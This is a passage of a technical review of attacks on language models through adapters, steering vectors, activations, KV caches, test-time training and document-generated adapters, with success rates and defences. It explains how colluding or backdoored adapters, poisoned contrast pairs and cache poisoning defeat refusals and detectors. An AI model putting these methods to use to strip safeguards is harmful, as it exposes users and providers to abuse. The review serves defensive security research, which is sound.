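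Those results probably overstate how well the method would work against a real attacker. The test used the same two triggers as the training set and assumed that the attacker doesn't try to evade detection. Lelle found that measures of concentration in a few large pieces were close to useless, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. In one pair of Lelle's adapters, the backdoor worked mainly through the feed-forward networks that follow attention, which this detector doesn't examine. The backdoor's success rate fell from 73.3% to 3.3% when the outputs of one matrix in those networks, across four layers, were replaced with a clean adapter's outputs.

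Weights may also reveal harmful training that involves no trigger. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for one model with 3 billion weights. Paul trained some of them on pairs of answers with the better and worse ones swapped, which pushed the model towards harmful or unhelpful answers. A classifier that used singular values and related measurements perfectly distinguished these from healthy adapters. But Paul had trained the healthy adapters by a different method, without pairs, so the classifier may have detected the training method rather than the harm.

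In a fairer comparison, the classifier also perfectly separated adapters trained to be harmful from adapters trained by the same method to be unhelpful, but the test included only five adapters. It failed completely on adapters built from steering vectors, rating them all healthier than every adapter trained on swapped pairs. The steering-vector adapters made the model produce gibberish, so they would have been poor attacks anyway. Across 24 other adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. That is good enough for deciding which adapters to test first, but not for approving one without testing it.

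### Adapters that are harmful only together

All these checks examine one adapter at a time, but users often add several together. If two adapters change the base weights W₀ by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the combined model's weights are W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that two adapters can each pass inspection alone but remove the model's safeguards when combined.

Adding two adapters' weights to a model can change its behaviour by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a harmful request produces an internal signal of 10, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 5. If each adapter lowers the signal by 4, the model still refuses with either one alone, because the signal is 6, but complies with both, because the signal is 2. Real models are more complicated, but Ding's measurements fit this pattern. Either adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more likely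 but barely affected refusals, which collapsed only when both were present.

Ding trained one adapter to write in Shakespeare's style and another to solve maths problems. The training rewarded each adapter for doing its own task and refusing harmful requests when used alone, and rewarded the pair for complying with those requests when combined. With Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced any harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Together they produced harmful answers to 100% of the requests according to one safety classifier and 91.1% according to another. With Llama 3 8B, the pair reached 98.2%. The pair succeeded less often on HarmBench, probably because the training requests came from AdvBench.

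The colluding adapters need no trigger. Combining either one with an unrelated coding adapter did not have the same effect. SafeLoRA, a check that compares an adapter's weights with a direction associated with safety training, could not clearly separate the colluding adapters from harmless ones. The attacker still has to get someone to combine the right adapters, for instance by recommending them as a set. A server that applies only one adapter to each request is not exposed to this attack.

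A hub that wants to test adapter combinations in advance faces a rapidly growing number of them. There are N!/(k!(N − k)!) ways to choose k adapters from N, which is close to Nᵏ/k! when N is much larger than k.

| Adapters combined | Combinations from a hub of 10,000 | Time on one machine at a minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 2 | 49,995,000 | 95 years |
| 3 | about 167 billion | 317,000 years |
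| Any number | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with 3,011 digits | Impossible |

Doubling the number of adapters in the hub multiplies the pairs by about four and the triples by about eight. Ding calls exhaustive testing intractable. That is true of triples and larger sets, but a thousand machines could test every pair in about five weeks. Ding found that three adapters hid the harm slightly better than two, so an attacker could respond to pair testing by using triples.

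The company that runs the model has a much easier task because it only needs to test the combinations it serves. With 20 approved adapters there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a company that has settled on one combination needs only one test. Colluding adapters work on ordinary harmful requests, so testing the combined model with such requests should expose them, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger the company doesn't know.

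### Correcting an adapter

A company can try to repair a suspicious adapter instead of rejecting it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the adapter's weights unchanged and adds steering vectors while the model runs. It computes the refusal direction once for the trusted base model and once with the adapter. It then pushes the activations in the last eight layers along the base model's direction, with a smaller adjustment for the adapter. The method takes under 20 seconds to prepare and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

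They tested it on five kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests, hidden in adapters for maths problems.

| Model | Backdoor success before | After LoRA-Patch | After, with adapters for a second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 71.1% |

The patch lowered accuracy on the maths problems by about two percentage points. On Llama 3 8B, where the patch worked best, the five backdoors still succeeded 39% of the time on average, with individual rates from 22% to 56%. The patch also works less well against an attacker who prepares for it. When Huo and colleagues trained the adapters to keep the base model's refusal directions, the patch's average relative reduction in backdoor success fell from 56% to 22%. Because the patch strengthens refusal, it has no obvious use against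 a backdoor like Lelle's, which makes a filter give the wrong label.

CSULoRA changes the adapter's weights instead. It takes the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, and finds the main input and output directions of that difference. It keeps the part of the adapter's change that fits both sets of directions and shrinks the other three parts, which fit only one set or neither. Each of these is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ), with

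λ = E/(E₀ + 0.05 Eₜ),

where E is the sum of squared entries in that part, E₀ is the same sum for the part it keeps, and Eₜ is the total. The larger a part is compared to the part that fits, the more it shrinks. But λ can't exceed 20, so every part keeps at least 1/21 of its size before the result is compressed back to the adapter's original rank.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report that this reduced harmful compliance from 60.58% to 1.73% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 48.85% to 1.35% on Gemma-3-4B. They tested only these two models, and they counted refusals by matching phrases, without judging whether the answers were harmful. In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues applied CSULoRA to adapters from eight professional fields, and attack success fell only from 54% to 44%. They found that the change needed to make an adapter safe points in almost unrelated directions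 from one field to the next, which may explain why a correction estimated once for the whole model doesn't suit every adapter.

The NeWTral method trains a network on pairs of adapters that differ only in whether the training data included safety examples. The network then turns a new adapter's weights into a safer version. Across seven base models, average attack success fell from about 70% to 13%, while accuracy in the adapter's field fell by 3.7 percentage points. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public hub. Each base model needs its own network, and the main tests involve adapters that openly lack refusals, not ones with hidden triggers.

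Arazzi and colleagues do not claim to stop a publisher who has a copy of the network and trains an adapter to survive the repair. A customer of the hosted assistant who wants forbidden answers could gain a similar advantage without a copy by uploading revised adapters until one still works after the repair.

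## What can altered activations and caches do?

A steering vector takes far less work to make than an adapter because it requires no training, and twenty pairs of short texts can be enough to make one. Even a vector made for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals.

### How to make a steering vector

The usual method starts from pairs of texts that differ in one trait. For example, one text in each pair might ask for an answer in lowercase letters, while the other makes the same request without that instruction. The model reads both texts, and the maker records the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. With N pairs, the vector is the average difference,

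v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)],

where xᵢ⁺ is the text with the trait and xᵢ⁻ is the text without it. Whatever the two texts have in common largely cancels out, so v should mostly represent the trait.

An outsider can supply the finished vector, the recommended strength, or the pairs the operator uses to compute the vector. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list several existing channels. llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, applies a downloaded vector with one command-line option. Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for popular models, though far fewer vectors than models.

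A customer of the hosted assistant who wants forbidden answers can upload a vector that points against the refusal direction, but an attacker who wants other people to use the vector has to hide that effect behind a useful purpose. The effect is easier to hide because vectors made without harmful intent often weaken refusals too.

### Side effects of honest vectors

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights. It measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates. One template forbids apologies and disclaimers, and the other makes the model begin its reply with a set sentence.

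Without steering, Qwen 14B complied with 4% of the harmful requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple template raised it to 80%. This was an unusually bad case, as steering without a template typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, the largest increase was 57 points, and some steering vectors lowered the rate by as much as 50 points.

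A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The cosine between the vector v and the refusal direction r was a better predictor. It equals vᵀr/‖v‖ when r has length one, and is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how much a vector changed the success of the set-sentence template. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained 2%.

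Li and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by subtracting the part of v that lies along r, but this shrank the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. Overlap with r therefore predicts the harm well but does not cause most of it. They suggest that v may also overlap with other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers recreate the part that was subtracted.

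In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might deploy to make a product more useful. They computed one from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with an opening that complies and one that refuses. The other makes the model answer in JSON, a structured data format. The attackers can only send messages and can't see or change the vector.

The compliance vector lowered Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%. This harm outweighs the small benefit, but it is not surprising, since the vector is built from the difference between complying and refusing. The JSON vector is a better test because it has no obvious connection to safety. It raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

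Both vectors also helped an automated attack that rewrites harmful requests to make them more persuasive. Against Llama 2 7B, its success rate was 77% without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other automated attacks also improved, but Xiong and colleagues tested those on only 50 requests, so the smallest gain, from 10% to 14%, was a difference of two requests.

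Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer. A chat model's opening words tend to determine whether it refuses. For example, a model that opens with a JSON bracket has skipped the usual apology and tends to continue the answer. Safety tests on the unsteered model would miss this effect, so the researchers advise developers to repeat the tests whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on.

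### Poisoning the contrast pairs

Aidakhmetov and colleagues produced the same side effect deliberately. Their attacker publishes contrast pairs for a harmless trait, such as writing in lowercase, in Spanish or with bold text. The attacker swaps some words for similar ones, such as "message" for "letter", but does not change the instruction that defines the trait. An automated search, run on the attacker's own copy of the model, picks swaps that make the resulting vector reduce refusal. In each set of 40 texts, the search changed about 120 tokens, or 6% of those it was allowed to change.

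Each swap moves v only slightly, because v is an average over 20 pairs, but the search chooses swaps whose effects add up. The clean vectors were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction r, with cosines within 0.10 of zero. After the swaps, their cosines with −r, which suppresses refusal, rose to between 0.22 and 0.59.

Poisoning the lowercase vector for Llama 3.1 8B raised its cosine with −r from 0.007 to 0.48, so at the same length and strength it pushes the activations about 70 times as far against refusal. The part perpendicular to r has √(1 − 0.48²), or 88%, of the vector's length, so the vector can still produce the advertised effect. The poisoned vector produced lowercase answers to 91% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for the clean one, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 55%.

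Across two models and four traits, the poisoned vectors made the models comply with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 points more than the clean vectors did. The advertised effect stayed within 7 points of the clean vector's in six of the eight cases and was stronger in the other two. In one of the eight, even the clean vector produced its trait only 14% of the time, so it would have been a poor disguise.

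A user who recomputed the vector from the published texts to check for tampering would find that it matches, because the vector does come from those texts. Testing it on harmless requests would reveal nothing either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked a strong language model to look for harmful or tampered texts, and it flagged only 17 of 960. A person might do better, because some swaps were clumsy, such as one that turned "recipe" into "receipt". The experiments covered only models with up to 8 billion weights, and the attacker needs a copy of the model, which rules out models available only through a company's servers.

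### Removing the harmful part

Subtracting the part along r worked much better on these poisoned vectors than on unpoisoned ones. It removed on average 82% of the extra compliance that the poisoning had caused and barely changed the advertised effect, probably because the attacker had targeted r itself, so most of the harm lay in the part that the defender subtracted.

To use this defence, a company needs access to the model's activations and sets of harmful and harmless prompts to compute r. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested a related defence, which rejects any vector whose cosine with −r exceeds a limit, against an attacker who knows the limit. They ran this test only for the lowercase vector on Llama. With the limit at 0.10, the attacker kept 3% of the original gain in compliance.

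That test was easier than it looks because the search still scored each swap mainly by how far it turned the vector towards −r, so the limit ruled out the swaps the search was meant to find. A stronger attacker would search for swaps that make the model comply, whichever direction they turn the vector. The small benefit of removing r from honest vectors suggests that directions other than −r can work.

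Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove instead of assuming that it is r. They replace v with v − u(uᵀv), where u is a unit vector, and rescale the result to the original length. Gradient descent adjusts u to restore the probability of refusal words, such as "cannot", in answers to harmful prompts. To limit side effects, the method requires the corrected vector to keep the model's answers on prompts about the intended trait close to those it gives with the original vector, and not to increase refusals of harmless requests. If u violates either constraint, the method gives it more weight.

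They tried this on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success averaged over the three traits and seven ways of presenting the harmful requests.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | With r removed | With u removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
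| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing r undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase in the three models. Removing u undid nearly all of it in Llama and lowered both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. Depending on the model, the corrected vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of the intended effect. Compared with the original vectors, they raised refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests by at most about four points.

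Li and Kasneci conclude that steering's harm to safety can be separated from its benefit, but the separation depends heavily on the constraints. When they dropped both in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. On Qwen, the method strengthened refusal beyond its original level, so it can do more than remove a harmful part.

The method needs access to the model's gradients and a separate optimisation for each vector. It also assumes that the defender knows what the vector is for and has suitable prompts to test it. It remained effective against three kinds of automated jailbreak that were not used in the optimisation, but those attacks change the prompt. The main experiments include no deliberately poisoned vectors and no attacker who designs a vector to survive the correction. Both repairs leave the model unchanged, unlike latent adversarial training,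 which trains a model to withstand disturbed activations.

### Replacing activations

Someone who controls the software that runs a model can also overwrite its activations for each prompt. In *Activation Surgery*, the attacker writes a harmless version of a harmful request, changing as few words as possible, and runs the model on both. At each layer, the attacker finds the activation entries at the last prompt token that differ most between the two runs, and moves those in the harmful run towards their values in the harmless run. The next layer computes its output from the altered activations. The model still has the harmful request in its context, but the signals that lead to refusal are weaker.

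With Llama 4 Scout, the attack produced useful answers to 32.8% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 7.1% without it. The attack could choose from 32 settings for each request, and people checked the best candidates by hand, while the 7.1% figure came from the model's single ordinary answer. In the cyberattack category, trying up to three twins per request raised the success rate from 39.8% to 69.1%.

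The attacker in this study has full access to the weights and the running model, so they could instead remove the refusal direction once, which takes much less work than writing a twin for every request. Replacing activations makes more sense for an attacker who can insert code into the serving software but can't change the weight file, or who wants the file to pass an integrity check.

### Why reusing a cache can be unsafe

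The model computes the KV cache from the input, but if the server keeps the cache for later requests, it can affect people who never saw that input. Because the cache is separate from both the input and the weights, neither a prompt filter nor a check of the weight file will detect a corrupted cache.

Every attention layer stores a key k and a value for each token it has processed. To process a new token, the layer computes a query q and gives each earlier token a score, qᵀk/√d, where d is the number of entries in k. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values. The stored keys and values therefore determine what the model takes from the earlier text.

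Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value also depend on the tokens before it. If two prompts begin with the same 500 tokens, the cache entries for those tokens are the same, so a server can reuse them without changing the answer. This is called prefix reuse. Sharing entries can still leak information, since a fast response reveals that someone else sent the same text. Prefix reuse doesn't help when the same document appears after different openings.

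Newer systems reuse a passage's cache entries wherever the passage appears. Those entries still depend on the text that came before the passage when the server first processed it. Designers have treated this as an accuracy problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, reusing entries this way lowered accuracy on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles from 73% to 58%. CacheBlend, a system that recomputes the entries for a selected share of tokens, raised accuracy to 68% when it recomputed 10%.

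*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is also a security problem when users share a cache. Suppose employees of one of the assistant's customers often ask about the same staff handbook. An attacker sends a prompt that places an optimised string before a passage from the handbook. The string influences the cache entries that the server stores for the passage. When an employee later asks a question with the same passage in the context, the server reuses those entries and the assistant gives the attacker's chosen answer, even though the attacker wrote nothing in the employee's prompt.

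This attacker sends only ordinary queries and can't read or write the cache directly. To prepare the string, the attacker needs a local copy of the same model or a similar one. Zhang and colleagues report that a single attempt succeeds 94% of the time on average when the copy is identical. The string has to be optimised, since a longer passage of plain misinformation in its place succeeded only 23.5% of the time.

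The attack was less effective when the strings were prepared on a different model. Strings prepared on Llama 3.1 8B changed the answers of Llama 3.3 70B about 75% of the time, but produced the chosen answer only 37% of the time. The attack also weakened as conversations grew longer, succeeding on average 55% of the time after 1,024 tokens of unrelated text and 47% after 2,048.

Recomputing more of the reused entries makes the attack less successful but gives up time that reuse was meant to save. The attack still succeeded 39% of the time when half the entries were recomputed. One method cut success to 11.5% by recomputing 80%, with 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20%. An attacker who expects recomputation can also include it in the optimisation, which raised success by up to 19 percentage points, even if the attacker guessed wrongly which method the server used or what share of entries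 it recomputed.

The main experiments assume that the attacker's entries get into the cache and stay there until the victim sends a query. In practice, the attack suits documents that a moderate number of people use, because popular passages will often have clean entries already and obscure ones may never be requested again. An attacker can time responses to test whether a passage is already cached, but those test queries may change what the cache holds.

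Operators can avoid the problem by not sharing such cache entries between users, or by computing each passage's entries without any preceding text. Some document retrieval systems already do the latter.

### Writing to the cache directly

Other studies assume an attacker who can change the stored numbers themselves. Suppose two earlier tokens have attention scores of 2 and 0, which softmax converts to weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the attacker changes the second token's key so that its score becomes 4, the weights switch to 0.12 and 0.88, and the model takes most of its information from the second token instead of the first.

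In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) disturbed stored keys by adding noise, setting them to zero or rotating them. On a test of finding answers in a passage, the score fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. These disturbances mainly damage the answers and give the attacker little control over what replaces them. The experiments used older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Three proposed defences remain unproven, because the disturbances used to test them were so mild that accuracy was 60% with or without a defence.

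Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tried to change the topic while four Qwen 3 models were explaining how to make espresso. They replaced part of the cache with entries from an explanation of how stars live and die. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and in all 64 they had overwritten entries in every layer. Some models switched at once, while one kept writing about coffee for roughly 800 tokens first. Others returned to coffee later or began repeating themselves. Even a model that had switched to stars could end with a summary table about espresso, apparently because the untouched part of the cache still held the original plan. The study tested only this pair of topics, so the success rate may not carry over to others.

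The studies differ greatly in the access they assume.

| Study | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An ordinary account on a server that shares cached passages between users, and a local model | A chosen wrong answer for another user |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Reading and writing stored cache entries, or intercepting them between machines | A change of topic in some runs |
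| Hossain and colleagues | Writing to stored keys while the model runs | Much less accurate answers |
| *Activation Surgery* | Full access to the running model and its weights | Answers to requests that the model would refuse |

Someone who can write any cache entry could store the same entries as Zhang and colleagues' attacker, and many others. But to get that access through software, an outsider would have to break into the server or the connection between its parts, and might then be able to read conversations or rewrite answers without touching the cache. The attacker with an ordinary account is therefore the more pressing concern for a hosted service that reuses cached passages in this way.

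## What if the model trains on text an attacker supplied?

When a service trains its model on a user's text before answering, the user can change the weights without uploading an adapter. The service computes the change, but from text the user chose. The change usually lasts for only one answer, which is enough for a user who wants forbidden content.

### Temporary weights

Antonelli and colleagues describe test-time training as an operator T. It takes the model's weights θ, some adaptation data D and settings λ, such as the number of training steps, and returns temporary weights:

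θ′ = T(θ, D; λ).

One plain gradient step changes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is the loss on D. Further steps repeat the calculation from the new weights. The model writes its answer with θ′, and the service then restores θ.

Who sets λ can matter almost as much as who supplies D. Antonelli and colleagues tuned the step size and adapter settings to suit one of their own attacks, separately for each of the smaller models and each number of steps. Their results therefore apply when the attacker can pick the settings or the provider's settings happen to suit the attack.

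Some newer model designs make such updates part of normal operation. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a layer whose state acts as a small set of weights, which the layer updates with a gradient step at each token. Every prompt is therefore training data for the layer, although its designers fix the loss and only this state changes. The attacks below target ordinary models, whose weights change only when the service trains them.

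### What the model trains on

All three attacks use the same kind of loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a text. Reducing the loss makes the text more likely. For example, a text with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.7.

A service might train only on the user's prompt x, to adapt the model to unusual inputs. This reduces

−log p(x).

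The loss doesn't involve the answer at all, so any effect on refusals is a side effect of making the prompt itself more predictable.

A service might also accept worked examples, so that the model can learn a new task from a handful of them. Training on pairs of a request xᵢ and an answer yᵢ reduces

−Σ log p(xᵢ, yᵢ).

In the attack, each xᵢ is a harmful request other than the one the attacker wants answered, and each yᵢ is only the opening of an answer that agrees to help. These openings are 10 to 20 tokens long and mostly restate the request. For the attack to work, the model has to generalize from these examples and agree to a request it did not train on.

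The most direct attack trains on the real request x together with an agreeing opening y, and reduces

−log p(y | x),

the loss on the opening given the request. Antonelli and colleagues present this as the supervised counterpart of methods that update a model from rewards while it works on a problem.

In principle, an attacker could search for the prompt and adaptation data that make a harmful answer most likely after training, but they would have to repeat the training for every candidate. Antonelli and colleagues did not try this. They picked the example pairs at random and usually left the request in its plain form, so a more determined attacker could probably do better.

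### How far refusals fall

The experiments tested seven chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, sampling ten responses to each request. ASR@10 is the share of requests with at least one harmful response among the ten. For each model, the table shows the best result from four step counts (1, 2, 5 or 10) when training changed only a LoRA adapter.

| Model | No training | Trained on the prompt | Trained on five examples | Trained on an opening |
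|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| Average | 4% | 17% | 95% | 93% |

An attacker would rarely need all ten tries. With examples or an opening, about three quarters of individual responses were harmful on average.

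The 17% for training on the prompt is less reliable because it depends on choosing the best step count for each model after seeing the results. When all seven models use the same step count, the average peaks at 13% after one step and falls to 6% after ten. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so Llama 3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% is a difference of two requests, and Qwen3 32B's result did not change.

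On 48 other requests, about weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, one step of training on the plain prompt raised Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 from 19% to 85%, but after five steps it was zero. Even Qwen3 32B's ASR@10 rose from 10% to 25%. A provider that trains on prompts can therefore damage its own safeguards without any attacker. It has to test the exact settings it uses, because a few more or fewer steps can reverse the result.

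Training the model on examples worked much better than showing it the same examples in a prompt. When the five pairs appeared as earlier turns of the conversation and the weights stayed fixed, average ASR@10 was 11%, compared with 95% after five training steps. This is good evidence that an update gives the attacker an advantage that the same text in a prompt does not. However, some prompt attacks work well without training. On Llama 3 8B, one that combined a template with an automatically optimised suffix succeeded on 68% of requests. Adding one training step raised this to 72%, and five steps raised it to close to 100%.

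The attack needs very little data. With five training steps, one example worked as well as five on Llama 3 8B, at 98%, but on Gemma 7B one example reached only 48%, compared with 94% for five. The examples also don't have to match the attacker's topic. When the researchers trained four models on one category of harm, such as harassment, and tested them on others, such as cybercrime, ASR@10 exceeded 85% for almost every combination. A provider therefore can't limit the damage by blocking only the most dangerous subjects from the training data.

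Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the training makes models more compliant in general, because refusals of harmless requests also fell. In Qwen3 8B, they dropped from 13% to 0.1%. Llama 3 8B fits this conclusion poorly. After five training steps on the harmful examples, it complied with nearly every harmful request but refused 58% of harmless ones, up from 30%. A small model judged the answers in this test and may have counted broken ones as refusals.

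### Broken answers that look harmful

Repeated training on one short text can ruin a model's output. The model may agree to the request and then stop, repeat that agreement endlessly, or produce a neat list of steps with no substance. None of these answers would help an attacker, but an automated judge may still label them harmful because of their agreeable tone.

To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers from their own experiments to 300 human-labelled ones. Their usual judge, Llama 3 70B, classified all 50 as unsafe, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. The size of the drop depends on how many broken answers they added, so it isn't an estimate of how much a typical attack study exaggerates.

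They tried two corrections. Simple rules for detecting repetition and copied prompts caught 45 of the 50. A language model asked only whether each answer had real content caught all 50, but at first it also rejected genuine answers that the benchmark had cut short. After they told it to ignore the cuts, accuracy rose to 92%. All the attack success rates above count an answer only if it passes this content check and the safety judge labels it unsafe.

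Any study that changes a model's weights or activations could have the same problem. Counting responses that lack refusal phrases, a common shortcut in research on adapters, is especially prone to it because gibberish also lacks those phrases.

### Comparing the model before and after

A provider could screen the text that users submit for training. Antonelli and colleagues instead propose a detector that compares the model before and after the update, without reading the training data.

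It relies on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions qᵢ, each with the opening tᵢ of an answer that agrees to help. For each pair it computes the drop in perplexity,

Dᵢ = PPL(tᵢ | qᵢ; θ) − PPL(tᵢ | qᵢ; θ′),

and then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the 100 drops. If the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 10, the score is 0.8. The provider rejects the update when the score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.56 for Llama 3 8B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

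In tests on four models with up to 8 billion weights, the detector caught every attack and raised at most one false alarm per model on 50 harmless updates (2%). All the attacks used five harmful examples and five steps. The private questions came from JailbreakBench, which borrows some material from AdvBench, the source of half the attacks. This overlap may have helped a little, but the detector did just as well on attacks built from the separate requests about weapons and drugs.

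None of these attacks tried to avoid detection. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade the detector by learning or guessing the private questions, or by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes changes in perplexity on similar public questions. The second method requires control over the loss, which some fine-tuning services may allow. An attacker who can only submit text has no direct way to add the penalty and should find evasion harder, but nobody has tested this.

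### When a retrieved page becomes training data

In these experiments, the attacker is the person asking the question. An attacker who edits a web page that the hosted assistant retrieves usually wants other people to get a false answer. Weaker refusals are of little use to this attacker, because most people who ask about the page's subject aren't making harmful requests.

Research on poisoned documents nearly always assumes that the weights stay fixed. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies of systems that retrieve documents and place them in the prompt. In 42 of the 64 studies mainly about attacks, the attacker plants malicious content in the collection before retrieval. The survey excludes attacks that act only through the model's parameters.

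These attacks work well on an unprotected system. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who added five passages to a large collection for each targeted question. Each passage combined a false claim with text that made the search engine rank the passage highly. The model gave the attacker's answer 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the question set.

One defence filters the retrieved passages before the model reads them. It groups the passages by meaning and keeps the largest group, then removes any whose opening nearly copies the question. When these two checks disagree, a language model can also compare a passage's claim with its own answer, given without any documents. The filter cut the attacker's success rate to between 3% and 14%. On one set of questions, attackers who paraphrased the question instead of copying it succeeded 32% of the time against the first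 two checks and 15% against all three. The third check took 16 to 19 seconds per question.

If the assistant also trains on the passages it retrieves, those passages enter the loss. As a legitimate example of training on supplied text, Antonelli and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun that trains a model on the nearest neighbours of its input. They did not test an attacker who had to get a page retrieved first, so their 95% doesn't apply there.

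The attacker who wrote the page would face several extra obstacles. The service might train on the page as running text, without pairing requests with answers. It would also train on other people's pages. If it retrieves 50 passages of equal length and the attacker wrote five, the attacker's text supplies a tenth of the terms in the loss, whereas in the experiments it supplied all of them. Antonelli and colleagues cite two studies of image classifiers that still give some reason for concern. In both, attackers made a model's predictions worse by poisoning the batch of images it was adapting to.

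### Turning a document into an adapter

A hypernetwork can turn a document into weights without any gradient steps at answer time. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads the document once, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from every layer. For each layer, it condenses them into eight lists of numbers, however long the document is, and turns each list into one row of A and one column of B, which produces a rank-8 adapter. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

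Longer documents get larger adapters. The hypernetwork splits them into chunks of about 8,000 tokens and stacks the results, so a document of 40,000 tokens produces five chunks and an adapter of rank 40. An attacker who writes a longer document can therefore cause a wider range of weight changes.

To train the hypernetwork H, Charakorn and colleagues have the original model answer a question x with the document c in its prompt. They then adjust H to reduce

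KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) ),

which measures how far the adapted model's predictions, made without the document, differ from the original model's predictions made with it. It is zero when the two match. On a reading test, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. Creating an adapter took less than a second.

Later work quickly extended the idea. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-weight model. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, given the correct preceding text each time, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of next tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% for the original. The paper also describes LatentSkill, a system that converts the instruction files that AI agents read before a task. This matters for security because such files direct a model's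 behavior, whereas an encyclopedia passage only supplies information. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) proposes generating adapters that enforce a chosen set of safety policies, so editing the policy text would be a way to change what the model refuses.

No published study appears to have attacked one of these hypernetworks through a document, so the risk has to be inferred from how they work and from related results.

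The hypernetwork's training objective is a reason for concern because it trains the hypernetwork to reproduce whatever the model would do with the document in its prompt. If the document contains a false claim or a hidden instruction that the model would follow there, an ideal hypernetwork would produce an adapter with the same effect, and the text would no longer be in the conversation, where a filter could catch it. But an ideal hypernetwork would also preserve every refusal that the model makes with the document in view, so the attacker would gain only concealment and persistence.

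Real hypernetworks only approximate this ideal, and an attacker with a copy of one might find a text whose adapter causes behavior that the same text could not cause in a prompt. Researchers have found harmless-looking example texts that produce a harmful steering vector, so a similar search could plausibly work here. It might also fail, because hypernetworks train mostly on ordinary documents and questions about them, and may reproduce instructions poorly.

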